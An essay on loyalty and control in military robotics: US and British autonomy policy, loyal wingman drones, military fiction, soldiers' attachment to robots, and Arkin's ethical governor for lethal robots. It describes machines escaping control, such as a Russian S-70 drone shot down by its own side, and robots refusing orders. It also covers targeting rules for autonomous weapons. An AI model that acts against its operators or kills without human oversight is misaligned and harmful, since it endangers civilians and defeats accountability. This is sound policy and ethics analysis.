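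The directive cites other directives, instructions and standards, but no fiction. This absence is weak evidence either way, because a document of this kind would be unlikely to cite a novel even if one had prompted it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, mentions the Terminator in *Army of None* (2018), but that book was written for general readers and published six years later, so it cannot show what the group had in mind.

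The trade website Breaking Defense wrote that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, at 24 pages instead of 15, might at first look like a Terminator to officials working on robotic weapons. Experts told the site that it was "more like R2-D2" because it came with a flowchart and a new advisory group and added no major new limits.

President Trump's June 2026 order gave the Pentagon ninety days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The White House also wants military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behavior toward given objectives, and wants to prevent companies from disabling or secretly altering systems that troops depend on. This last aim reflects an unusual worry about loyalty, that a machine might obey its manufacturer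 instead of its owner.

In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the update sped up fielding, cut testing short or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the order. In July 2026, Just Security still described the update as pending, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

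### Trust in British doctrine

British military writers have referred to films more openly. In 2011, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published by the Ministry of Defence's doctrine center, asked whether the world was already drifting toward a "Terminator-like reality". The paper's concern, which differed from that of the films, was that war would become more likely once machines had taken over its risks and removed some of its horror.

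The same paper called a machine autonomous only if it could understand its commanders' higher-level intent, and added that such systems would in effect be self-aware. By this standard neither Patriot nor the Harpy drone is autonomous, but Laumer's tank in "Combat Unit" would easily qualify, because it acts on its own idea of what its commander would want. The idea need not have come from fiction, since "commander's intent" is a standard military term for what junior officers must understand so that they can carry on when orders fail to arrive. The definition may simply describe what is expected of a good junior officer. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticized the definition as out of step with those of other governments.

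Later British documents deal with trust more directly. *Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2018 paper from the doctrine center, says that military advantage will depend on combining people and machines effectively. The ministry's 2022 policy, which Enemark quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is close to the American standard. Both governments also want trained users who understand what a system can and cannot do, and controls those users can follow. The main difference is that Directive 3000.09 uses the vocabulary of operators and weapon systems, while the British paper uses that of teams.

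Enemark doubts that team language solves the problem of control. People tend to overestimate the reliability of automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a fast and confusing battle, a pilot may feel there is no choice but to accept what the machine reports. Enemark calls this trust forced and therefore false, and thinks it probably contributed to Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. Those crews did not need to believe in a faithful machine to rely on it, because they had too little time and information to do anything else.

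### Where "loyal wingman" comes from

A loyal wingman is a drone that flies with a crewed fighter and takes direction from its pilot. One of the term's earliest known official uses is in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a long-range plan for uncrewed aircraft. The plan contrasts loyal wingmen, which accompany a particular aircraft, with swarms, which fly to an area by themselves while one person monitors them. A loyal wingman might scout, attack air defenses or serve as a weapons "mule", carrying extra missiles for the pilot to use. The plan does not explain the word "loyal". Given the contrast with swarms, it may have meant little more than that the drone stays with its leader, though the phrase sounds as if it might come from a novel.

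The term "wingman" comes from formation flying. In *The wingman concept*, a message to airmen, Boster, a commander at a training base, explains that the smallest fighting unit in the fighter community is a pair of aircraft whose pilots support each other and keep watch for each other. The Air Force has long told stories about loyalty between wingmen. An article from Fairchild Air Force Base recalls how Bob Pardo, during the Vietnam War, used the windscreen of his fighter to push a crippled one by its tailhook. He kept pushing after one of his engines caught fire, until all four airmen in the two aircraft could eject over Laos. The Air Force at first reprimanded Pardo for losing his aircraft and did not award him a medal for the rescue until 1989.

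Pardo was loyal to a comrade, and this somewhat hurt his standing with his superiors. Supporters of the drones want a tamer kind of loyalty. Heather Penney, a former fighter pilot whom Enemark quotes, wants the drones to "defer to their human's control" as a human wingman defers to the leader of the formation. The name therefore suggests the warmth of a relationship between two people, although the drone is supposed to be an obedient machine.

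Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force did the most to make the phrase "loyal wingman" famous. In 2019 they unveiled a drone called Loyal Wingman, and in 2022 they renamed it Ghost Bat, after an Australian bat that hunts in groups. It made its hundredth flight in March 2025, according to European Security & Defence's *CCAs, RCs, Loyal Wingmen and Effectors* (2025). The US Air Force prefers the drier term "collaborative combat aircraft". It designated the first two the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, according to its *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*. Manufacturers have since announced new names, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force flight tests drone wingman carrying (inert) weapons* (2026).

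The older phrase is still in use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's First Unmanned Fighters Are Here* calls the same aircraft "loyal wingmen". MeriTalk reported that Major General Joe Kunkel told an audience he had wanted "this loyal wingman or this truck that had extra missiles". Like the mule in the 2009 plan, the truck suggests that officers who use the phrase may be thinking of a delivery vehicle as much as a companion.

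Fiction appears later in the record. Smithsonian Magazine's *My Wingman is an AI* reports that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, compared Skyborg, an AI system for such drones, to R2-D2. Roper made the comparison in 2019, ten years after the Flight Plan, so it cannot explain where the name came from, but it does show a senior official using a loyal fictional robot to explain a weapons program. Marketing may have helped the name spread, since a manufacturer would want customers to think of its drone as faithful, but the Air Force used the name long before Boeing did. The documents do not show where "loyal" came from. Pilots already praised loyalty in each other, so someone could have chosen the word without drawing on fiction.

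Whatever its origin, the name could still affect how much people trust the aircraft. An article in War on the Rocks argues that human-like cues and terms can make people more willing to work with military AI, and cites studies in which people found human-like digital assistants more intelligent and credible. Pilots tend to talk about trust in more practical terms. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a Navy tactics instructor said that aviators must be able to trust drones as much as human wingmen, and that the way to build that trust is to fly with them. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes how aviators now come to trust an aircraft through preflight checks, a signature from the sailor responsible for the plane and thousands of hours in the air.

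Keeping control of the drones is likely to be hard. When he was secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall envisaged up to five for each fighter, with the pilot directing them like a quarterback calling plays. A nearby pilot has some advantages over a distant operator, because short radio links are harder to jam and commands arrive a few seconds sooner. But Enemark fears that a pilot in combat will be too busy to check what the drones propose to shoot, and might miss a civilian aircraft on a list of targets. An executive at the arms manufacturer Raytheon has suggested that pilots could send the drones toward an enemy position and let them "fire at will". The Air Force is currently more cautious. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that people kept oversight of the weapon's release when a YFQ-44A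 fired a missile at a digital target.

One such partnership failed in October 2024, when a crewed Russian jet shot down an S-70 drone flying near it over eastern Ukraine. Russia had developed the S-70, a large stealth drone, to work with its Su-57 fighter. The drone's operators had apparently lost control of it and did not want it to land intact in Ukrainian hands. Destroying it was the only remedy left once it stopped doing what its own side wanted, even though it had not come under enemy control.

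### Fiction that armed forces choose or commission

The US Marine Corps has included Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959) and Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985) on its reading lists, and both are now regularly discussed in the military. Neither is about a loyal war machine. Heinlein's infantry wear powered armor that moves as they move, so whether it will obey is never in question. In Card's novel, a gifted boy commands a fleet of ships flown by human pilots in what he thinks is a training simulation, and finds out afterward that the ships and the deaths were real. If officers learn anything about autonomous weapons from it, it is probably that someone can control a weapon perfectly without knowing what it is doing.

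These lists include fiction mainly to teach leadership, and a book's inclusion shows only that some official thought it worth reading. A Marine may never have opened the book, or may have read it at fourteen and enlisted partly because of it, in which case the list would reflect an earlier influence.

P. W. Singer, a political scientist, and August Cole, a former defense journalist, write fiction for military readers. They call it "useful fiction", or FICINT, a name modeled on the abbreviations for kinds of intelligence. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war in which China seizes Hawaii after sabotaging American electronics, and it has hundreds of endnotes on the real technology behind the plot. It soon appeared on military reading lists. The Pentagon later named a project to develop uncrewed ships Ghost Fleet Overlord. The name looks like a tribute to the novel, but it could also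 come from an old nickname for mothballed ships.

The main danger from machines in *Ghost Fleet* is that the enemy has tampered with them. Singer and Cole came closer to writing about a loyal machine in *Burn-In* (2020), in which an FBI agent and former Marine has to test a robot partner. She is skeptical at first and has to learn, through long and sometimes dangerous use, which tasks she can trust it with. The robot is for police work, so it is at most similar to the loyal war machine. Still, trust in the novel has to be established by testing, which is much closer to Directive 3000.09 than to Laumer's stories.

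Armed forces have also asked for stories directly. The US Army's Mad Scientist program, which studies future warfare, ran a contest for science fiction set between 2030 and 2050 and received about 150 entries. The Marine Corps published *Science Fiction Futures* in 2016 to illustrate an official forecast, and in 2023 Britain's defense laboratory published *Stories from Tomorrow*, which it had commissioned from Singer and Cole. Cole's story "Automated Valor" (2018), written for British Army planners, shows soldiers fighting alongside robots in a city. Robots in these stories mostly serve as equipment, because the sponsor wants to know how a unit would fight with them, and a machine with its own code of honor would make that harder to explore.

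France went further by making writers part of its defense planning. In 2019 its Defense Innovation Agency announced a Red Team, and the agency and PSL University recruited about ten authors and illustrators to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. Officers and scientists discussed the scenarios with them, and the defense ministry kept some of the results secret. In two of the published scenarios, the danger comes from people and technology makes it worse. One describes a floating nation of stateless pirates, and the other a city whose inhabitants live in such different virtual realities that nobody can organize an evacuation.

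Red Team member Romain Lucazeau had already written a major novel about loyal machines. *Latium* (2016) takes place after humanity has died out and left intelligent warships behind. A constraint derived from Asimov's Laws forbids the ships to harm living beings, so they cannot properly defend their dead masters' territory against an alien invasion. French planners were therefore working with a novelist who had explored the drawbacks of built-in obedience. Nothing in the published scenarios indicates that they asked him about it, although some of the secret ones might.

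Loyal machines appear in this official fiction but are far from central to it. A link between the fiction and decisions is even harder to find. Sponsors can count entries and readers, and they often report that a story started a useful conversation, but neither shows that a story changed anyone's plans.

### What engineers told Singer

Before writing novels, Singer interviewed robot builders, soldiers, officials and science fiction writers for *Wired for War* (2009), a study of military robotics. In a chapter on what inspires them, he argues that science fiction shapes real technology, and many of them readily agreed.

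Helen Greiner co-founded iRobot, the company that made both the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a small tracked robot that American troops used in Afghanistan and Iraq to search caves and deal with bombs. She has often said that R2-D2, the loyal robot in *Star Wars*, captured her imagination when she saw the film as a child.

But R2-D2 had little influence on the PackBot's design. The robot grew out of a Pentagon research program to develop a tough, portable robot for soldiers. An operator steers it by remote control, and its most distinctive feature is a pair of flippers that help it climb stairs. If Greiner had never seen the film, she might have become a different kind of engineer, and the Pentagon might have bought a similar robot from someone else. Her account is good evidence about her choice of career, but not about the robot's design.

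Her co-founder Rodney Brooks was inspired instead by HAL, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Brooks admired HAL's ability to talk and live with people, and the killing did not much bother him. The company took its name from Asimov's *I, Robot*, but Brooks told Singer that its products did not follow Asimov's Laws because he could not build the Laws into them. His case suggests that an engineer can take ambition from a story while ignoring its moral and its technical ideas.

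Such testimony has other weaknesses. Singer looked for interesting people rather than a random sample, so there is no way to tell how many engineers had no favorite robot. He also left out people who loved R2-D2 as children but went into unrelated fields. His subjects were describing events from decades earlier, and repeating a story to many reporters may have changed how a founder remembers it.

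There is better evidence of fiction's influence for other weapons. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes atomic bombs, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In March 1934 he sent pages from the novel to the head of a British electrical company to show what such a discovery might lead to. He later assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and said he had understood the danger because he had read Wells. The letter dates from the time, and the book helps explain his decision to keep the patent secret. What Greiner and Brooks told Singer is much weaker evidence, and neither claimed otherwise.

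### Robots on bomb-disposal teams

Troops named some of the robots that Greiner's company built and held funerals for them. For a study completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter, a researcher at the University of Washington (not the political scientist Charli Carpenter), interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, from every branch that does this work. She asked them about the robots they used to inspect and destroy explosives from a safe distance.

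The soldiers all regarded their robots as tools. Yet many had named theirs, often after a celebrity, a wife or a girlfriend, and some had painted the name on its side. One team slept in its truck for most of the week, with the robot in the aisle between them. The youngest member called it Danielle, so that he would have a woman to cuddle with at night. When an explosion destroyed a robot, soldiers were usually angry at first about losing expensive and important equipment. Some also felt a kind of loss, and might say "poor little guy" or mention a funeral.

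The soldiers were clearly joking in many of these cases, and a mock funeral may be as much about their own narrow escape as about the robot. Carpenter also found a less expected kind of attachment, in which some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt that its clumsiness reflected badly on them. Others said they could tell which colleague was driving it from the way it moved. Seeing the robot as part of oneself is almost the opposite of the bond in Laumer's "A Relic of War", where the townspeople love Bobby as someone separate from themselves.

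With only 23 volunteers, the study cannot show how common such feelings are, and it did not test the effects of fiction. Soldiers can form this kind of attachment without the influence of films, though some of these soldiers had no doubt seen *Star Wars*, and a film can supply a name or a joke. The robot goes toward the bomb so that a person does not have to, which would be reason enough to feel grateful to it. Crews in the Second World War also named their bombers after sweethearts, as with the *Memphis Belle*, and no popular story about a faithful thinking bomber inspired the custom.

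Movement alone can also make people see a mind. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, including a bully and a pair of lovers. Johnson's *Finding AI Faces* applies this idea to military teams of people and machines, and begins with David Hume's eighteenth-century observation that we find faces in the moon and armies in the clouds.

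Stories can still strengthen the effect. In a study published in 2015, Kate Darling and two colleagues at MIT asked people to hit a small toy robot with a mallet, and told some of them the robot's name and a short personal history first. People who scored high on a measure of sympathy for others hesitated longer, and this link was stronger when the robot had a story. The story was a few lines about that particular robot, so the result does not show that growing up with fictional robots such as R2-D2 would have the same effect. Soldiers on a long deployment can, in any case, give a robot a history themselves.

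The fondness can become strong enough to interfere with a test, as in a case Joel Garreau described in the *Washington Post* in 2007. The roboticist Mark Tilden had built a many-legged machine that cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. It was working as designed, dragging itself forward on its last leg, when the colonel in charge called the exercise inhumane and stopped it.

It is uncertain whether such feelings affect decisions in combat. Carpenter's interviewees said that the risk of losing a robot did not influence whether they sent it into danger. She was less sure, and worried that attachment might make operators hesitate, especially as robots became more lifelike. Singer tells of a soldier who ran fifty meters under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. He may have been fond of it, but he may also have reasonably judged it worth the risk, because a bomb-disposal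 team without its robot has to walk up to the next bomb. These robots were remote-controlled, so an operator who trusted one was trusting his own skill or a teammate's. The interviews don't show how the same soldiers would feel about a robot that chose its own targets.

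## Designs for a weapon that follows the laws of war

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and his students designed software to stop a robot from firing when the laws of war forbid it, and tested the software in simulation. Arkin was trying to build into the weapon some of the restraint that American policy leaves to people. His software is the closest real counterpart to the honorable machine of fiction, although a commander can overrule it.

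Routledge, Arkin's publisher, quotes him telling the *New York Times* in 2008 that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", which he called a research hypothesis. The human standard was not very high. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* lists some of Arkin's reasons for thinking that robots could do better. Their sensors might detect more than people do, they would not get angry, and engineers could design them not to distort new information to fit earlier assumptions. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin's first long report on the design as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

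### The ethical governor

The main part of the design is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as a "bolt-on component". It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and checks every proposed attack before a weapon fires.

The governor works from two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Obligations come from the rules of engagement alone and say what the robot must attack on this mission. Programmers write each rule as a logical statement that is either true or false in a given situation. People must also have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it beforehand. The governor then asks four questions in order:

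1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it holds fire, and it may move to get a better look.
2. Would the attack break any prohibition? A single one is enough to block it.
3. Does at least one obligation require the attack? If none does, the robot holds fire even though the attack would be lawful.
4. Can the robot attack without causing disproportionate harm to civilians? It searches its weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else.

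If I means that the robot has identified the target, F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions that the attack might break, O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations that might require it, and P means that a proportionate way to attack exists, the rule is:

Fire only if I and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ) and P.

The rule favors not shooting. A robot with no obligations on its list would never fire, even if it found lawful targets. If an enemy it has identified surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

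### Fighters at a cemetery

In one test, a simulated drone flies a fixed route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. Its basic program is to attack every enemy it identifies, so when it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in one of the zones, it proposes an attack.

The drone has identified the soldiers, so I is true. They are inside the kill zone, so the attack would not break the prohibition on firing outside it. But another prohibition protects cultural property by barring attacks on identified targets close to a cultural landmark, and the programmers have classed cemeteries as landmarks. One of the F terms is therefore true, which makes the condition false. The governor blocks the attack and reports to the commander which rule it would break. It does not go on to check the obligations, so an order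 to attack groups of soldiers has no effect.

Arkin's team based the scenario loosely on a real event. In 2006, American officers had a drone image of what they believed were about 190 Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and they held their fire. The governor made the same decision, which suggests that its logic works but not that it would do better than the officers.

The simulation also supplied the facts the governor used. If the drone's map had left out the cemetery, that prohibition would not have applied and the attack might have gone ahead. If the drone had mistaken wedding guests in an open field for soldiers, the governor would not have applied the rules protecting civilians. The Bolo in "The Last Command" has the same problem when it mistakes a city for a fortress.

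### Putting a number on guilt

After the robot fires, a second program, the ethical adaptor, compares the harm the attack did with the harm the robot had predicted. If the attack did more harm than predicted, the program adds to a running total that the designers call guilt, although they stress that the robot does not feel anything. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

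The amount of guilt from one attack is a weighted sum of four things, multiplied by a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. The four things are friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond the level allowed for a target of that importance, and damage to civilian buildings beyond the level allowed for such a target.

In the worked example, a drone drops a guided bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then find two dead noncombatants, and the drone detects a badly damaged building. Each death has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties were one grade worse than allowed, with a weight of 50, and so was the damage to buildings, with a weight of 25. The scaling factor is 0.75:

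0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum is 100, at which point the drone loses all its weapons and can only do jobs like reconnaissance. If its bombs had a limit of 50 and its missiles a limit of 75, it would now have lost its bombs but kept its missiles. Another attack with the same result would bring the total to 115.5 and disarm it completely. Guilt never goes down during a mission, though an operator can override the restriction.

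Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, to demonstrate that the program runs, but the formula still shows what the robot's conscience responds to. The two deaths account for only 1.5 points, and almost all the rest comes from exceeding the permitted level of harm. A robot that killed two civilians within its limits would hardly change its behavior. Friendly casualties have infinite weight in the example, so a single one would disarm the drone. On a more important mission, with a scaling factor of 0.5, the same bomb would add only 38.5 points.

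The adaptor also needs information about what happened. In the example, friendly troops nearby report the deaths. Where there are no friendly troops, the drone would have to count the dead from the air, and any it missed would not add to its guilt.

### Who has the last word

Arkin's robot can refuse an order, but a commander can override its governor by explicitly accepting responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a "responsibility advisor", a program that shows operators before a mission what they will be answerable for. A commander who ordered the robot to shoot prisoners would get a refusal and a warning but could still insist, knowing that there was a record. Changing the stored laws of war requires permission from two people, though both may work for the same government.

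*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the Army, calls the software an artificial "conscience" and summarizes an online survey by Arkin's team that closed in October 2007. Of those who answered, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. But 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life at all, so some respondents must have wanted a right of refusal for robots they thought should never kill. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figures do not describe the general public.

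### A steam engine and a "friend of humans"

Like Asimov's Three Laws, the governor ranks a ban on harm above obedience. A journalist drew the comparison in Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), which introduced Arkin's work by way of robot laws similar to Asimov's. Arkin and colleagues do not mention fiction in their explanation of the governor. They say they named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. They took the rules from the laws of war, the duty to actively reduce civilian deaths from the philosopher Michael Walzer, and the guilt formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty. Arkin must have known of Asimov's Laws, as nearly every roboticist does, but that does not make them a source of the design. Unlike Asimov's robot in "Runaround", which gets stuck between two laws of similar strength, the governor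 blocks a prohibited attack no matter how strong the order is.

Christopher Toscano, a US Navy lawyer, brings up fiction much more readily. In *Friend of Humans*, a legal article in favor of developing autonomous weapons, he adopts Arkin's governor and argues that such weapons could uphold chivalry. In his view, the machine would be no more chivalrous than a sword, but its programming could produce merciful or courageous acts. In one of his examples, a commander told a US helicopter crew in Iraq to shoot a wounded man who was crawling away. The pilot hesitated, then killed him. Toscano suggests that an autonomous weapon could "refuse or second-guess" the order, wait to see whether the man was still a threat, and call for someone to secure him.

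Such a weapon would in effect be an honorable machine, but Toscano does not credit a fictional one. His title phrase comes from Singer's *Wired for War*, where it describes how people in Japan and other Eastern cultures regard robots. He mentions films mainly to explain why critics are afraid, naming *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *I, Robot*, and he dismisses the idea of weapons going rogue as "pure science fiction". He also says that real armies will do nothing like what Laurel and Hardy do in *March of the Wooden Soldiers* (1934), where they set off an army of toy soldiers at the push of a button. He offers no evidence that the films caused the critics' objections, most of which concern civilians and accountability.

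Toscano's article opens with a quotation from Nobuhiro Watsuki about how people, not swords, create new eras. Watsuki is the author of *Rurouni Kenshin*, a manga about a swordsman who has sworn never to kill again. Toscano returns to the quotation's idea in his last sentence, which predicts that people will create a new era by making weapons that obey the law better than soldiers do. The quotation suits his argument, but nothing in the article indicates that the manga led him to it.

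### Recognizing a civilian

Arkin's design assumes that a robot can tell soldiers from civilians and estimate its own certainty. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to outperform people eventually. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and Human Rights Watch think the proposal fails because of this assumption. Many fighters wear no uniform, so a man with a rifle may be an insurgent or a farmer guarding his sheep. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and why.

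Machines can recognize a gesture much more easily than a person's status. According to Toscano, South Korea's SGR-A1, an older robotic sentry gun built for the border with the North, can recognize raised arms as surrender and hold its fire, unlike ED-209 in *RoboCop*. But it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and treats anyone who enters the demilitarized zone as an enemy. Its makers avoided this problem by putting it where civilians are not supposed to be, and soldiers keep the authority to fire.

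Toscano would extend this approach, starting in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, and having the robot treat all unidentified people as civilians. The best argument for such caution is that a robot does not need to protect itself. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out that it can therefore hold fire when in doubt, while a soldier might reasonably shoot in self-defense. A robot at a checkpoint could let a suspicious car come very close. This would save lives if the army was willing to lose robots and nobody the robot was protecting stood nearby. It would not help when the robot was confident but wrong, because the robot would hold fire only when in doubt.

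### Weighing lives against military advantage

The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and commanders differ over what counts as excessive. The governor's prototype avoids this problem by using a table. People rate each target's military importance from 1 to 5, and the table lists how much civilian harm the robot may cause at each rating, from none at 1 to a high level at 5.

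In a second test, the drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. It selects a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A human officer might have made the same choice, but the software is applying an earlier decision. Whoever filled in the table had decided, without knowing about the taxi, that some civilian deaths were acceptable for a target of this importance.

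Toscano accepts that proportionality is partly subjective, but replies that commanders could set the values before each mission, governments could impose lower limits, and lawyers and engineers could agree on criteria. This is workable, and armed forces already use formal methods to estimate civilian harm. But it would also make a bad limit easy to apply many times. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant marked by an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. The army disputed the report. If it is accurate, a governor set to those limits would have allowed the attacks.

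The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better numbers would solve the problem. Her chapter on algorithmic ethics in the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis is titled "Engineering Moral Failure?" She has argued since her book *Death Machines* (2018) that military technology encourages people to treat ethics as a technical problem with a correct solution. In her view, a moral decision about killing requires someone to face the possibility of being wrong and to bear the burden of the choice. A program that returns "permissible" may relieve people of that burden without making the killing more justified.

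Arkin's defenders can answer that the people in the taxi care more about surviving than about whether somebody agonized over them. That would be a powerful reply if robots did kill fewer civilians, but showing that they do would require evidence from something closer to war than a simulation. Schwarz's concern would also remain if officers who trusted the governor approved attacks they would otherwise have questioned.

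### Who answers for a mistake

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made accountability central to the debate with his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He argues that a war can be fought justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose a highly autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned that the weapon could make choices they did not foresee. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because the commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts without others controlling each act but is not a fully responsible agent. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

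Toscano calls the comparison absurd. He argues that an autonomous weapon is always a weapon, and that a commander who sends it into battle is answerable for it, as a captain is for a ship that runs aground. He adds that its recordings would make investigations easier, and cites a British marine who killed a wounded Afghan in 2011 and told his comrades to keep quiet. Footage from a helmet camera helped convict the marine.

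Much of Sparrow's argument still holds in Toscano's own hardest example. An autonomous aircraft sets out to kill an insurgent leader and instead kills his innocent twin brother, a doctor visiting the area. The designers, programmers and commander have all done their jobs properly. Toscano answers that the commander could still be reprimanded or lose the post. That might make commanders more careful, but it punishes someone who, by assumption, did nothing wrong, which is the unfairness Sparrow objects to.

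The argument is weaker against Arkin's design than against the weapons Sparrow had in mind. The governor applies fixed rules and reports which ones blocked an attack, so investigators could often trace a death to a bad rule, a wrong map or an override. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the robot misidentifies someone for reasons no one could have foreseen. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and Sparrow's critics ask why machines should be different. In "Robots and Respect" (2016), Sparrow puts more weight on the idea that killing an enemy with respect for their humanity requires a relationship between people, which a machine cannot have.

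### A lawful weapon in an unjust war

The governor has no rule about whether a war is just. An invading army could install it, obey every rule about hospitals and prisoners, and conquer a neighbor with few civilian deaths. The philosopher Peter Asaro worries that robots would make such wars more likely by reducing losses for the side that has them. Toscano answers that technological superiority alone has never caused a war, and that people at home may still turn against a war when they see its victims. Both points could be true even if wars are easier to start when a country expects fewer losses.

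Arkin's defenders could say that the laws of war require no more of soldiers, who can lawfully fight for an unjust cause. But soldiers sometimes do more than the law requires. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite Soviet troops did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament building, where crowds of civilians had gathered. A working governor might also have refused to fire on the crowd, but it would not have checked whether the men giving the orders had any right to give them.

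### What newer AI has changed

Machines have become much better at recognizing things since 2009, and the hardware is now cheap. In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that an autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. In an interview, Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow said that someone had fired the drone in the general direction of a gas station, and that it recognized the propane tanks and tried to crash into them. He doubted that it was fully autonomous, since people had chosen the station and the type of target, and he noted that the Harpy drone has long done something similar with radars. The civilian deaths, the weapon's Russian origin and its use of a widely available Nvidia chip seemed new to him.

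A drone like this solves the easier part of Arkin's problem, because a propane tank looks the same no matter who is standing next to it. The governor would also have had to determine whether the gas station was a lawful target, how many people were at the pumps, and whether destroying it would justify their deaths. A designer who does not care about these issues can omit the checks and have a working weapon sooner.

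Large language models could spare programmers from translating every rule into logic by hand, as Arkin's had to. A modern model can read rules of engagement in plain English and apply them to a description of a scene. Bächle and Bareis note that military planners have already tried such models in war games. But a model's judgment comes from its training, so an engineer cannot look up the rule that led to a decision, as they could with Arkin's governor. A designer could combine the two by letting the model describe the scene and the governor decide whether to fire. If the model confidently misidentified people, though, the governor would not catch the error.

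## What officials say

The senior American officials who spoke most openly about autonomous weapons asked for machines that obey orders, whereas Arkin wanted a robot that could refuse an unlawful one. The officials mentioned the Terminator several times, nearly always as a name for a weapon the United States should not build. American diplomats in Geneva used drier language, but two political scientists have found the idea of a loyal Terminator in it too.

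### Selva's "terminator conundrum"

In January 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, used the phrase "terminator conundrum" at a public event in Washington. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), the moderator had asked him about driverless convoys and underwater drones. Selva replied that such vehicles were now relatively simple to build, and that the conundrum was what to do about one that could kill and had an intelligence of its own. "How are we going to know what's in the vehicle's mind," he asked, supposing for the moment that it had one.

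The moderator objected that a smart sea mine already explodes when it detects a certain sound. Selva called such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent", because an engineer specifies what triggers them and testers know what they will do. He would let an AI system learn for itself what a target looks like and then find one, but a person would have to decide to attack it.

Selva worried about predictability much more than about a machine revolt. His line between robotic and autonomous weapons also differs from the one in Directive 3000.09. The Harpy drone, which looks for radar signals specified by its makers, is arguably autonomous under the directive, but Selva would call it robotic. A drone that learned from pictures to recognize propane tanks, and dives at one without human approval, would count as autonomous under his definition.

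In January Selva called for a national and international debate about whether to build weapons that decide to kill. By August he sounded more certain. Garamone (2016), writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported that Selva found it unacceptable to leave the use of deadly force to an on-board computer and called this "a fairly bright line". His position was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which allows such weapons if senior officials approve them. Selva expected some countries to violate any treaty, but he wanted governments to agree on limits first so that they could tell when someone was moving toward building "something like a Terminator" with "no conscience".

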